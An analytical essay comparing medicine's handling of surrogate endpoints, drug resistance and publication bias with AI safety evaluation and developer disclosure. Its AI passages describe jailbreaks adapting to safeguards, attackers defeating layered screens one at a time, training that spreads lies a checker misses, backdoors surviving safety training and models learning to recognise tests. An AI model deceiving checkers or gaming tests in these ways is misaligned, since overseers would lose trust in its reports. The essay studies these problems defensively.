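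In Fukui's simulations, the apparent effect of a safety instruction depended on what was measured and when. When the authority figure ordered silence, Japanese-speaking agents refused 74% of the time if all of them had the instruction and 52% if none did, yet the instruction did harm by Fukui's pathology index. In English, agents with the instruction refused 37% to 75% of the time in two early episodes of coercion, but only 2% of the time by a later one. A benchmark that ended after the early episodes would have missed this drop.

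*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* sets out three levels of evidence for trusting a surrogate. The lowest is a plausible biological link between the surrogate and the outcome. The second is an association between the two in individual patients, such as the one between extra heartbeats and death. The highest is a set of randomised trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls for both the second and third levels. Blood pressure meets this standard when the treatment is a drug that lowers it.

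Many surrogates in use lack support from randomised trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 37 surrogates that companies had relied on in British appraisals of cancer drugs. Eleven had support from randomised trials, seven from observational studies and twelve from clinical opinion. The companies offered no evidence for the remaining seven. DeMets and colleagues discuss a test of tumour shrinkage, a popular surrogate, for a group of immune drugs. Across 24 trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was 0.57, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.89. They add that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for the next.

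Refusal rates and most safety benchmarks are at the lowest level. Comparing models already on sale could at best raise them to the second, since a developer whose models refuse more may also monitor its users more closely, which could itself reduce harm. To reach the third, developers would need to test many interventions, comparing a treated and an untreated copy of the same model each time. They would run the benchmark on both copies, randomly assign real sessions to one or the other, and check whether larger benchmark gains accompanied larger falls in harm. They could then detect an intervention that mainly taught the model to recognise tests, because it would improve the benchmark score without improving behaviour in real sessions.

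This is feasible for common, mild harms. At 2,400 sessions per copy, enough to detect a fall in the rate of harm from 2% to 1%, 24 pairs of models would need about 115,000 sessions, which a large developer has in a day. Training the pairs would be the expensive part, and the correlation might still be as uncertain as it was for tumour shrinkage. The result would also apply only to the kinds of intervention in the set.

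Directly measuring the worst harms in a trial is not feasible. Researchers cannot randomly assign would-be poisoners to a model that refuses or one that doesn't, then count the victims. They can have volunteers attempt harmless stages of such a project with each model and measure how far they get. This measure is still a surrogate, but it is closer to the outcome than a refusal rate is.

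## Drug resistance and adaptation against alignment measures

A treatment can do well in a trial and then stop working. For the first six months of Britain's first streptomycin trial, tuberculosis patients on the drug did much better than those on bed rest, but their advantage then shrank. Crofton often saw patients improve and then get worse as their bacteria became resistant. After six months, laboratories could still grow the bacteria from the sputum of 47 of the 55 patients on streptomycin. *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* (Bignall, Clegg and colleagues, 1950) reports that 35 of 41 patients in that trial had developed strains more than ten times as resistant as an ordinary one, usually within two months.

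Alignment measures might lose effectiveness in the same way. People who try to get around a model's safeguards might adapt to these measures, and so might the model itself during training.

### Where resistant bacteria come from

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the cells die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, full of bacteria that the virus can't infect. In the early 1940s biologists still disagreed about whether the virus made a few bacteria resistant or killed all but a few that were already resistant. Testing the survivors could not settle the question, because their offspring would be resistant in either case.

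Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, settled whether a virus causes resistance in bacteria or kills all but those that had already mutated, for one virus and one bacterial strain. They grew many small cultures separately, each from a few hundred cells or fewer, exposed them to the virus only at the end, and counted the survivors. If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so the number of survivors should vary little between cultures, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of survivors depends heavily on when those mutations happened. A cell that mutates nine doublings before the end leaves 512 resistant descendants, while one that mutates a single doubling before the end leaves two. Most cultures should then have few or no resistant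 bacteria, and an occasional culture should have hundreds.

In one experiment with 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria and 17 had one, but four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 resistant bacteria per culture, and the variance was 6,431. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, so the counting method did not cause the spread. The variation between cultures showed that the resistant bacteria were present before exposure to the virus.

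The same data give the mutation rate. If each culture has m mutations on average, the share of cultures with none is e⁻ᵐ. Here that share was 29/87, or 0.33, so m is 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so the rate is about one mutation per 220 million bacteria.

Luria and Delbrück were somewhat lucky that the bacterial strain in their 1943 experiment had no working CRISPR system. According to Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, about half of all bacteria have this defence system, which can store pieces of a virus's DNA and pass the resulting resistance on to offspring. In those bacteria, exposure to a virus can cause resistance.

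Resistance to streptomycin fits the mutation theory. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes measurements by the bacteriologist Marjorie Pyle, who found that resistant bacteria could increase from 1 in 88,750 at the start of treatment to 1 in 367 five weeks later. The drug could produce this increase by killing the sensitive bacteria, without changing any of the others.

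Bignall and colleagues suspected that streptomycin-resistant bacteria were at a disadvantage without the drug, since they stayed rare until patients took it, and that they might die out during breaks in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 45 patients to four schedules, two of which gave streptomycin only in alternate weeks or alternate months. Resistance appeared no later with breaks than without, and in one patient it first appeared during a break. With only 9 to 13 patients in each group, the trial could have missed a short delay, but the researchers had calculated that it was large enough to detect a one-month delay.

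### Why two drugs can work where each one fails

Giving two drugs at once worked much better. Suppose that a patient has 10⁸ bacteria, that one in a million resists drug A, and that one in ten million resists drug B. The expected numbers are:

Resistant to A: 10⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 100

Resistant to B: 10⁸ × 10⁻⁷ = 10

Resistant to both: 10⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁵

Either drug alone leaves some bacteria alive, but the two together probably kill them all, because only about one such patient in 100,000 would have a bacterium that resists both.

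The doctor has to give both drugs at the same time. If she starts with A alone, the 100 survivors can multiply back to 10⁸ bacteria. All of them will resist A, and about ten will also resist B, so switching to B will fail too. In the simulations in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, two drugs together did better than even a well-timed sequence of much stronger drugs, as long as no single mutation made cells resistant to both.

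The Medical Research Council tested the idea by combining streptomycin with para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), another tuberculosis drug. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that resistance to streptomycin appeared in 70% of patients who took it alone for 120 days, but in at most 9% of those who took both. Resistance was also less common at a higher dose of PAS. Within five months, 41% of patients taking 5 grams of PAS a day developed resistance to streptomycin, compared with 7% of those taking 20 grams.

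Two drugs are not always enough to prevent resistance. A patient with severe tuberculosis may have 10¹⁰ bacteria. If one in 100,000 resists each drug, we should expect one bacterium that resists both (10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵). A third drug with the same resistance rate lowers the expected number that resist all three to 10⁻⁵. It also protects patients who catch a strain that already resists one of the drugs. Standard treatment now uses at least four drugs over six months.

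This arithmetic assumes **independence**, meaning a bacterium resistant to A is no more likely than any other to resist B. **Cross-resistance**, in which one change protects against both drugs, breaks the assumption. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* gives the example of an efflux pump, a protein that pumps drugs out of the cell. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million has a pump that removes both A and B. Such a pump is rarer than resistance to either drug alone, but we should now expect one doubly resistant bacterium among the patient's 10⁸, 100,000 times as many as before.

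### Cancer and adaptive therapy

In 1979 the Canadian researchers James Goldie and Andrew Coldman applied Luria and Delbrück's reasoning to tumours. If α is the chance that a new cancer cell is resistant to a drug, a tumour of N cells contains no resistant cell with a probability of about

e^(−αN)

With α at one in a million, that probability is 90% for a tumour of 100,000 cells, 37% for 1 million cells, and about 0.005% for 10 million. A tumour can therefore go from probably curable with one drug to almost certainly incurable in about seven doublings. This was an argument for treating early and with several drugs.

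Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, used a more detailed model to calculate the prospects of 22 patients with advanced cancer. They assumed that 50 different mutations could make a cell resistant to each drug:

| Treatment | Calculated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One drug | Practically 100% for every patient |
| Two drugs, no mutation defeats both | 0.1% to 28% |
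| Two drugs, one mutation defeats both | 68% to practically 100% |

These results come from calculations, not from patients who took the drugs. But they show that the benefit depends heavily on independence, since a single shared mutation was enough to remove most of it.

If doctors cannot cure a cancer, they may do better to leave alive some cells that they could kill. Drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells compete for space and nutrients. According to *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial*, constant treatment at the highest tolerable dose selects most strongly for resistance, because it kills the sensitive cells that compete with the resistant ones. In **adaptive therapy**, doctors stop the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive, let them grow back, and then treat again.

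In *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) modelled this competition with equations that ecologists use for rival species. They then tried the method with abiraterone, a drug that stops the body from making testosterone. Doctors paused the drug when a patient's PSA, a blood protein that tracks the cancer, fell below half its starting level, and resumed it when PSA returned to its starting level. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* reports the final results. The cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in the 17 patients on adaptive therapy, compared with 14.3 months in 16 patients on standard dosing. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with standard dosing, and the adaptive group spent 46% of the time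 off the drug.

That is a large difference, but the trial was tiny, and the patients in the comparison group had chosen standard dosing. *Response to Mistry*, the researchers' reply to a critic, says the two groups had similar tumour grades and PSA levels at the start, but acknowledges that the comparison was not randomised. A randomised trial called ANZadapt should give a better answer. *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer* gives its planned enrolment as 168 patients, and ANZUP, a cancer trials group in Australia and New Zealand, describes the trial as in follow-up. Bignall's breaks failed, which is a reason for caution, although he scheduled them by the calendar rather than by the state of each patient's disease.

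### Attackers who adapt to safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. People try many such prompts and share the ones that work. When the developer blocks the known ones, the prompts still in circulation are those its safeguards miss. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in much the same way, and safeguards, like antibiotics, can become less effective over time. A safeguard that stops nearly every attack on the day of release may stop far fewer a few months later.

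An attacker can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and reword the request, whereas a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help the bacterium. A developer who finds that one test prompt in a million gets through can't treat this rate as fixed, as a doctor roughly can with a mutation rate, because someone searching for a weakness will succeed more often than the test prompts did.

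*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) compares alignment with immune systems and computer security, both of which developed through long arms races. It recommends that defences keep changing as threats change. The advice is sensible, but the paper proposes design principles and does not measure how quickly safeguards lose effectiveness. Developers could measure this by giving the same group of skilled attackers access to a fixed set of safeguards for several months and recording their success rate each week.

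Developers also need defences against harmful training data, because data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026). The harm can also be unintended. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several studies in which models became broadly misaligned after training on harmless or unrelated data.

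### Training away only what a check can see

The other possible parallel is inside training. Suppose that a model answers honestly 90% of the time, tells lies that a checker catches 9% of the time, and tells lies that the checker misses 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. A very simplified version is:

new share = old share × score / average score

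If honest answers and lies the checker misses both score 1, and lies it catches score 0, the caught lies disappear. The checker then reports no lies, but the ones it misses rise from 1% to 1.1% of answers and stay there.

Now suppose missed lies score 1.2 because raters prefer them to the truth. In each round, missed lies gain 20% relative to honest answers. After 25 rounds they are more common than honest answers, and the checker still reports no lies. The checker doesn't cause this growth, since lies that raters prefer would spread without it. But its clean result would convince the developer that training had worked.

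Training a model against the lies it is caught telling resembles the selection that produces drug resistance, but it selects among answers that all come from one set of weights. An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria and leaves resistant ones unchanged, whereas this training changes weights that the missed lies may also depend on, so those lies could become rarer too. OpenAI's researchers saw a helpful effect of this kind when a little training on secure code almost fully realigned a misaligned model.

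The difference between training and mutation can also make the problem worse. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which direction to change each weight to improve the score, then moves the weights a small step that way. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. Training can therefore build a way around a check even if no earlier version of the model could get around it. In this respect it is more like CRISPR, where exposure causes the change, than like the mutations Luria and Delbrück counted.

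Pre-training still affects how a model responds to fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that traced features behind emergent misalignment back to pre-training documents. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to confine its misbehavior to the kind shown in its training data, but that general misalignment fits the data better and is more stable. If these findings hold, fine-tuning may mostly strengthen tendencies the model acquired in pre-training.

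Researchers could borrow Luria and Delbrück's design to investigate this. They would train 20 copies of a partly trained model further, each with a different random seed, and compare how often each copy shows a certain fault. If the rates varied widely, with a few very high ones, the fault probably arose by chance during the later training. If the rates were similar, the fault could have been present at the start, or the later training could reliably produce it. Testing the original model would help distinguish these two explanations, unless the fault was present but hidden.

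Faults can survive safety training because they stay hidden, which has little to do with resistance. Reis and La Cava cite models with deliberately implanted backdoors that survived several kinds of safety training. If the trigger never appears during training, there is no misbehaviour to correct. Similarly, a drug may miss a dormant infection because the bacteria are inactive. Reis and La Cava also cite work in which safety training bypassed a model's toxic abilities without removing them, so others could easily bring them back.

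Adaptive therapy has no obvious counterpart in AI alignment. It depends on drug-sensitive cancer cells competing with resistant ones and holding them back. A model has no population of well-behaved copies that compete with badly behaved ones, so leaving some visible misbehaviour in place would not restrain the hidden kind.

### Layered safeguards as drug combinations

Developers often use several safeguards at once. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to screen the user's prompts, and use a third to check the answers. They hope for the same benefit that doctors seek from drug combinations. If each of two screens misses one harmful request in 1,000, and their misses are independent, only one in a million will get past both.

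Independence is at least as doubtful here as in medicine. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose one in ten of the requests that get past the first screen also gets past the second. Both screens then miss one request in 10,000, 100 times as many as if they failed independently. This could easily happen if the developer built both screens from the same language model or trained them on the same examples. A request in an obscure language or an unusual code might get past both for the same reason, much as one pump can remove two different drugs from a cell.

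Reis and La Cava therefore recommend what they call strategic diversity, in which developers combine methods that look at a model's behaviour with methods that look at its internal activity, and test a model with different methods from those used to align it. They say a developer who uses the same method for both is "doomed to success", because the test will miss whatever the training missed. This is good advice, but using different methods doesn't guarantee that their failures are independent. Developers can check by running the same attacks against each safeguard separately. If the share of attacks that get past both is much higher than the product of the two miss rates, the safeguards share a weakness.

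Even independent layers can fail if an attacker can work on them one at a time. A bacterium that resists only one of two drugs given together still dies, so partial resistance doesn't help it, but an attacker who learns which layer blocked a request can keep the part that worked and change the rest. If one attempt in 1,000 beats each layer, an attacker who must beat both at once needs about a million attempts on average, while one who can solve them separately needs about 2,000. Letting attackers do this is the same mistake as giving drug A first and drug B later. Developers can make it harder by returning the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, and by suspending accounts long before they reach 2,000 attempts.

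### Reserve drugs and reserve tests

Doctors also slow resistance by using antibiotics less. *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015) describes how Britain's Ministry of Health controlled supplies of streptomycin until November 1949, partly because the drug was scarce and partly because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread. Officials warned in a memorandum that year that careless use endangered the community as well as the patient. Doctors now call such restraint **antibiotic stewardship**. The World Health Organization lists certain antibiotics as a reserve for infections that other drugs cannot treat.

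Antibiotic stewardship has not stopped resistance from rising. The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations it monitored. Laboratories are more likely to test infections that have not cleared up, so the resistant share of all infections may be lower.

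Safety tests also become less informative with use. If developers train a model on a test, or on material written to resemble it, a better score may show only that the model has learned the test. Developers can keep some tests out of training for this reason. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic, used AI agents to search for training methods that improve a model's scores on safety benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure. The researchers then checked the best method with Petri, an automated audit that questions a model over many turns, and the model still behaved more safely. This is better evidence than the benchmark scores alone. But Anthropic notes that Petri is also only a proxy for real-world misalignment, and that the study did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Testing that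 would be like following the streptomycin patients for another six months to see whether the benefit lasted.

A developer can also make a test's results unreliable without training on it, by using it to choose between models. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, all of which misbehave on 5% of prompts, and gives each a 200-question test. By chance, the best version will typically misbehave on only about 2.5% of the questions. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, the score will understate the real rate by half. This is selection in the biological sense, with the developer doing the selecting. If some versions were also better at recognising tests, the developer would tend to pick those. To get an accurate figure, the developer has to retest the chosen version on questions it didn't use to make the choice.

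A reserve test is easier to protect than a reserve drug in one way, because a company can keep its questions secret whatever its competitors do. A hospital that saves its best antibiotic can still admit patients whose bacteria became resistant to it elsewhere. But once anyone publishes a test, every company that collects text from the web may end up training on it, and no developer can make it secret again. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tests, as doctors need new antibiotics, though a new test usually costs far less than a new drug.

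## Selective reporting, trial registration and disclosure by AI developers

A developer has good reason to keep a safety test's questions secret. Keeping the results secret is more harmful, because people who see only the good results will be misled even if those results are all true.

Suppose researchers run 200 trials of a useless drug. At the usual threshold, about ten trials will show a significant difference by chance, and about five of those will favour the drug. If journals publish only those five, a doctor who reads everything in print will find five sound trials, all positive. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979 (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). In his worst case, the journals contain only the 5% of studies that came out positive by chance. **Publication bias** is now the term for the general tendency to publish favourable results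 more readily.

### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

Measuring publication bias requires finding the unpublished trials. For new drugs in the United States, the FDA has a list of them, because a company must register every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The company must state the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance, and later submit the results, including the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyse.

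Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with the medical journals. They covered 12 antidepressants and 74 trials with 12,564 patients:

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
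| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the trials in the FDA's files, 51% were positive, but 94% of those published in journals (48 of 51) appeared to be. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so their size does not explain why they were not published.

Turner and colleagues also calculated the drugs' effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If patients' results follow a normal distribution, the average patient on the drug did better than 62% of patients on placebo in the FDA's data and 66% in the journals.

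The effect size for the published trials alone was 0.37 when calculated from the FDA's figures. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the extra 0.10, and more favourable reporting of the published trials accounts for the other 0.04.

The average effect of antidepressants stayed clearly above zero when Turner and colleagues counted every trial, though that does not settle whether a patient would notice an effect of 0.31. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, asked whether more than a thousand randomised trials had created an "evidence myth", which is too strong a term for that average effect. The missing papers would have misled doctors whoever was responsible, but Turner and colleagues did not prove that companies hid their failures, because they could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the papers or journals had rejected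 them.

### Switching the outcome

In 11 trials, the drug did not clearly beat placebo on the outcome the company had named in advance, but the published article presented the trial as positive. Nine of the articles left out the result for that outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

This is **outcome switching**, and it can make a useless drug look effective because most trials measure many outcomes. Suppose a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes. The chance that at least one significantly favours the drug is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome named beforehand. The true figure would be lower because real outcomes usually overlap, but researchers can raise it by choosing between several ways of analysing each one.

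A later example shows how the choice of analysis can change a result. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two negative trials of desvenlafaxine that were published only as a single combined paper with a positive result. Combining trials is legitimate and can reveal an effect that each is too small to detect. But when Turner and colleagues combined the two using the method planned in advance, the result was still not significant (p = 0.27). The published paper had used a different method to account for patients who dropped out. It did report the separate negative results, on the fifth page of its results section.

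Their 2022 study repeated the earlier comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals openly reported seven as negative and did not publish six; the remaining two were the desvenlafaxine trials. For the older drugs, journals had openly reported only about one in ten of the trials that the FDA did not judge positive. The gap between the journals' effect size and the FDA's had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

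The improvement is probably real, but it is less certain than the number of trials, 30, suggests. The eight trials that were not reported openly tested only two drugs, and five of them tested vilazodone. A company tends to report all its trials of a drug in the same way, so this is closer to a comparison of four drugs than of 30 trials.

### Registering trials in advance

**Prospective registration** is meant to prevent both problems. Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial in a public database and name its main outcome. Anyone can then see that the trial exists and check whether the published outcome is the one the researchers originally chose.

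The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% within five months. In 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post their results, whether or not a journal published them.

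*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of trials legally required to report results had done so on time, and 64% had reported them at all. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that the US government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines for late results but had not, and that many journals still published trials registered late or never. The editors' rule had a large effect early on because researchers need to publish in journals, but researchers have little reason to follow it when a journal doesn't check the registry.

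Reporting checklists deal with a different problem, articles that leave out what readers need to judge a trial. They can improve these articles, but they can't reveal trials that were never published. The best known checklist, CONSORT, dates from 1996. Authors who follow it name the main outcome, explain how they randomised patients, and include a diagram accounting for every patient who entered the trial. The 2025 revision has 30 items, including a new section on open science that covers where readers can find the registration, the protocol, the analysis plan and the data.

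Registered reports are a newer approach. Before a study begins, the journal reviews its question and methods and decides whether to publish the results. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, though few major medical journals did.

### Did registration make the good results disappear?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. One trial in each period found harm: CAST, in which heart-rhythm drugs killed patients, and the Women's Health Initiative trial of combined hormones.

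Like Semmelweis's figures for his first clinic, this is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin considered several possibilities:

- Later trials might have compared the treatment with another effective drug, which is harder to beat. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- Failed trials might once have gone unpublished. But these trials were so large and expensive that researchers published nearly all of them.
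- Ordinary care improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the trend, and it is what seems to have happened to beta blockers.
- The institute became more closely involved in designing the trials. Nearly 80% of the later ones had its direct involvement.

Judging by their list of trials, a change in the outcomes measured explains little of the fall in the share of trials showing a benefit. More than half of the earlier trials had a surrogate as their main outcome, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones, and surrogates are easier to improve. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell from about seven in 14 to one in 21.

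The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, their organisers could have presented that measure as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Outcome switching could therefore have produced the earlier results, but there is no proof here that it did. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall in the success rate.

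*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials from many branches of medicine, and 33 of them (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The 8% figure should therefore not be taken as typical of large trials, either. The very large trials tended to have less favourable results than the earlier, smaller ones.

### Picking the best score for a leaderboard

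AI developers also leave some test results unpublished. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site allowed a few preferred companies to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points.

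Part of such a gain can be genuine, because a company that picks the best of ten different versions may be releasing a better model. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires versions whose scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. If the ten versions were equally good and their scores varied only through luck in the voting, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would gain about 15 points. But the study also tested several versions on the real site and found that a company can gain an advantage even if the versions are identical or nearly so.

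The site's operator is in much the same position as the FDA because it has a record of every private test. It could publish how many versions each company tried, and collect new votes on the chosen version before ranking it. No outsider has such a record when a developer runs a safety benchmark on its own computers. The developer could run the benchmark with 12 different prompts and publish only the best result, and readers could not tell.

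### What developers put in their safety reports

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card or model card, that describes how they tested a new model. They mostly decide what to include and when to publish it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That spring, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing its model card.

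STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the closest thing to CONSORT for such reports. It first covered tests of whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it describe how they built and scored a test, which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, and how well people did on the same questions. These details matter because a low score can mean either that the model is harmless or that the developer didn't try very hard to bring out its abilities. Like CONSORT, STREAM doesn't prevent a developer from describing one test fully and leaving out another.

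Studies of how AI affects people could adopt medicine's standards more directly, because they are often randomised trials. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the CONSORT checklist, already covers trials of AI systems in patient care. Researchers who follow it report which version of the system they used, how people worked with its output, and what errors it made. Researchers who give volunteers a model and measure how far the volunteers get with the harmless stages of a weapons project could report the same things. They could also register the trial and its main outcome before recruiting anyone.

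AI developers could register the tests they plan to use to support a public claim that a model is safe. Before the final version is ready, the developer would name the benchmark, the measure, the number of attempts and the score that would count as a failure, and would later publish the result whatever it was. Registering every test would be impractical, because developers may run thousands a day while training a model.

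Someone would also have to enforce registration for AI developers. Medical journal editors could insist on it because researchers need to publish, but an AI company can release a model without a journal's approval. Large customers and leaderboard operators have some influence, and a regulator that could block a release would have more.

### Evidence that the public did not see

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of the risks from its own models. The misalignment section argues that the risk is low, based on eight claims. Two of these are that the models probably can't do much in secret and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely.

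METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section using an internal version that included material the public had not seen. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

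Some of the withheld material changed their view, including examples that made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Similarly, the unpublished trials in the antidepressant files showed a much smaller effect than the published ones (0.15 compared with 0.37).

One such case doesn't show that AI companies generally hide the worst of what they know. Anthropic might also withhold an example of failed monitoring because publishing it could help someone evade the monitor. Withheld material also doesn't always matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the information the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

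A reviewer can also find mistakes in what a company does report, as the FDA's statisticians do when they reanalyse a trial. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

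METR's review differs from the FDA's in two large ways. The FDA learns of a trial before it starts, so a company can't easily conceal it later. METR reviewed a report that Anthropic had already written, and nobody outside Anthropic, including METR, could list the tests that the company had left out of both versions. Outsiders can also obtain the FDA's reviews. Turner and colleagues got four of their 12 sets from the agency's website and eight from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Nobody can yet get the internal version of Anthropic's report in either way.

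### Who may publish and who may redact

The October review was written under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication or remove any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which affected the conclusions. Newer agreements give evaluators more freedom:

| Arrangement | Can the company stop publication? | What can it remove or delay? |
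|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Yes | Anything |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, announced 15 October | No | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in mid-November | No | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The second arrangement gives six METR staff access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems. A Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) describes this access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and adds that the six have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), names four assessors, each working within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

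Even without a veto, a company can remove much of the evidence from a report. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

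METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers have to take much of this on trust, which is harder because METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

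In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be one. Gyges considered METR too small and too close to the companies, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The October review weakens the charge of closeness somewhat, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence while Anthropic still had a veto. The objection about authority stands, because embedded evaluators depend on the continued consent of the company they evaluate. A drug company, by contrast, can't withdraw the FDA's access to its trials and still expect approval.

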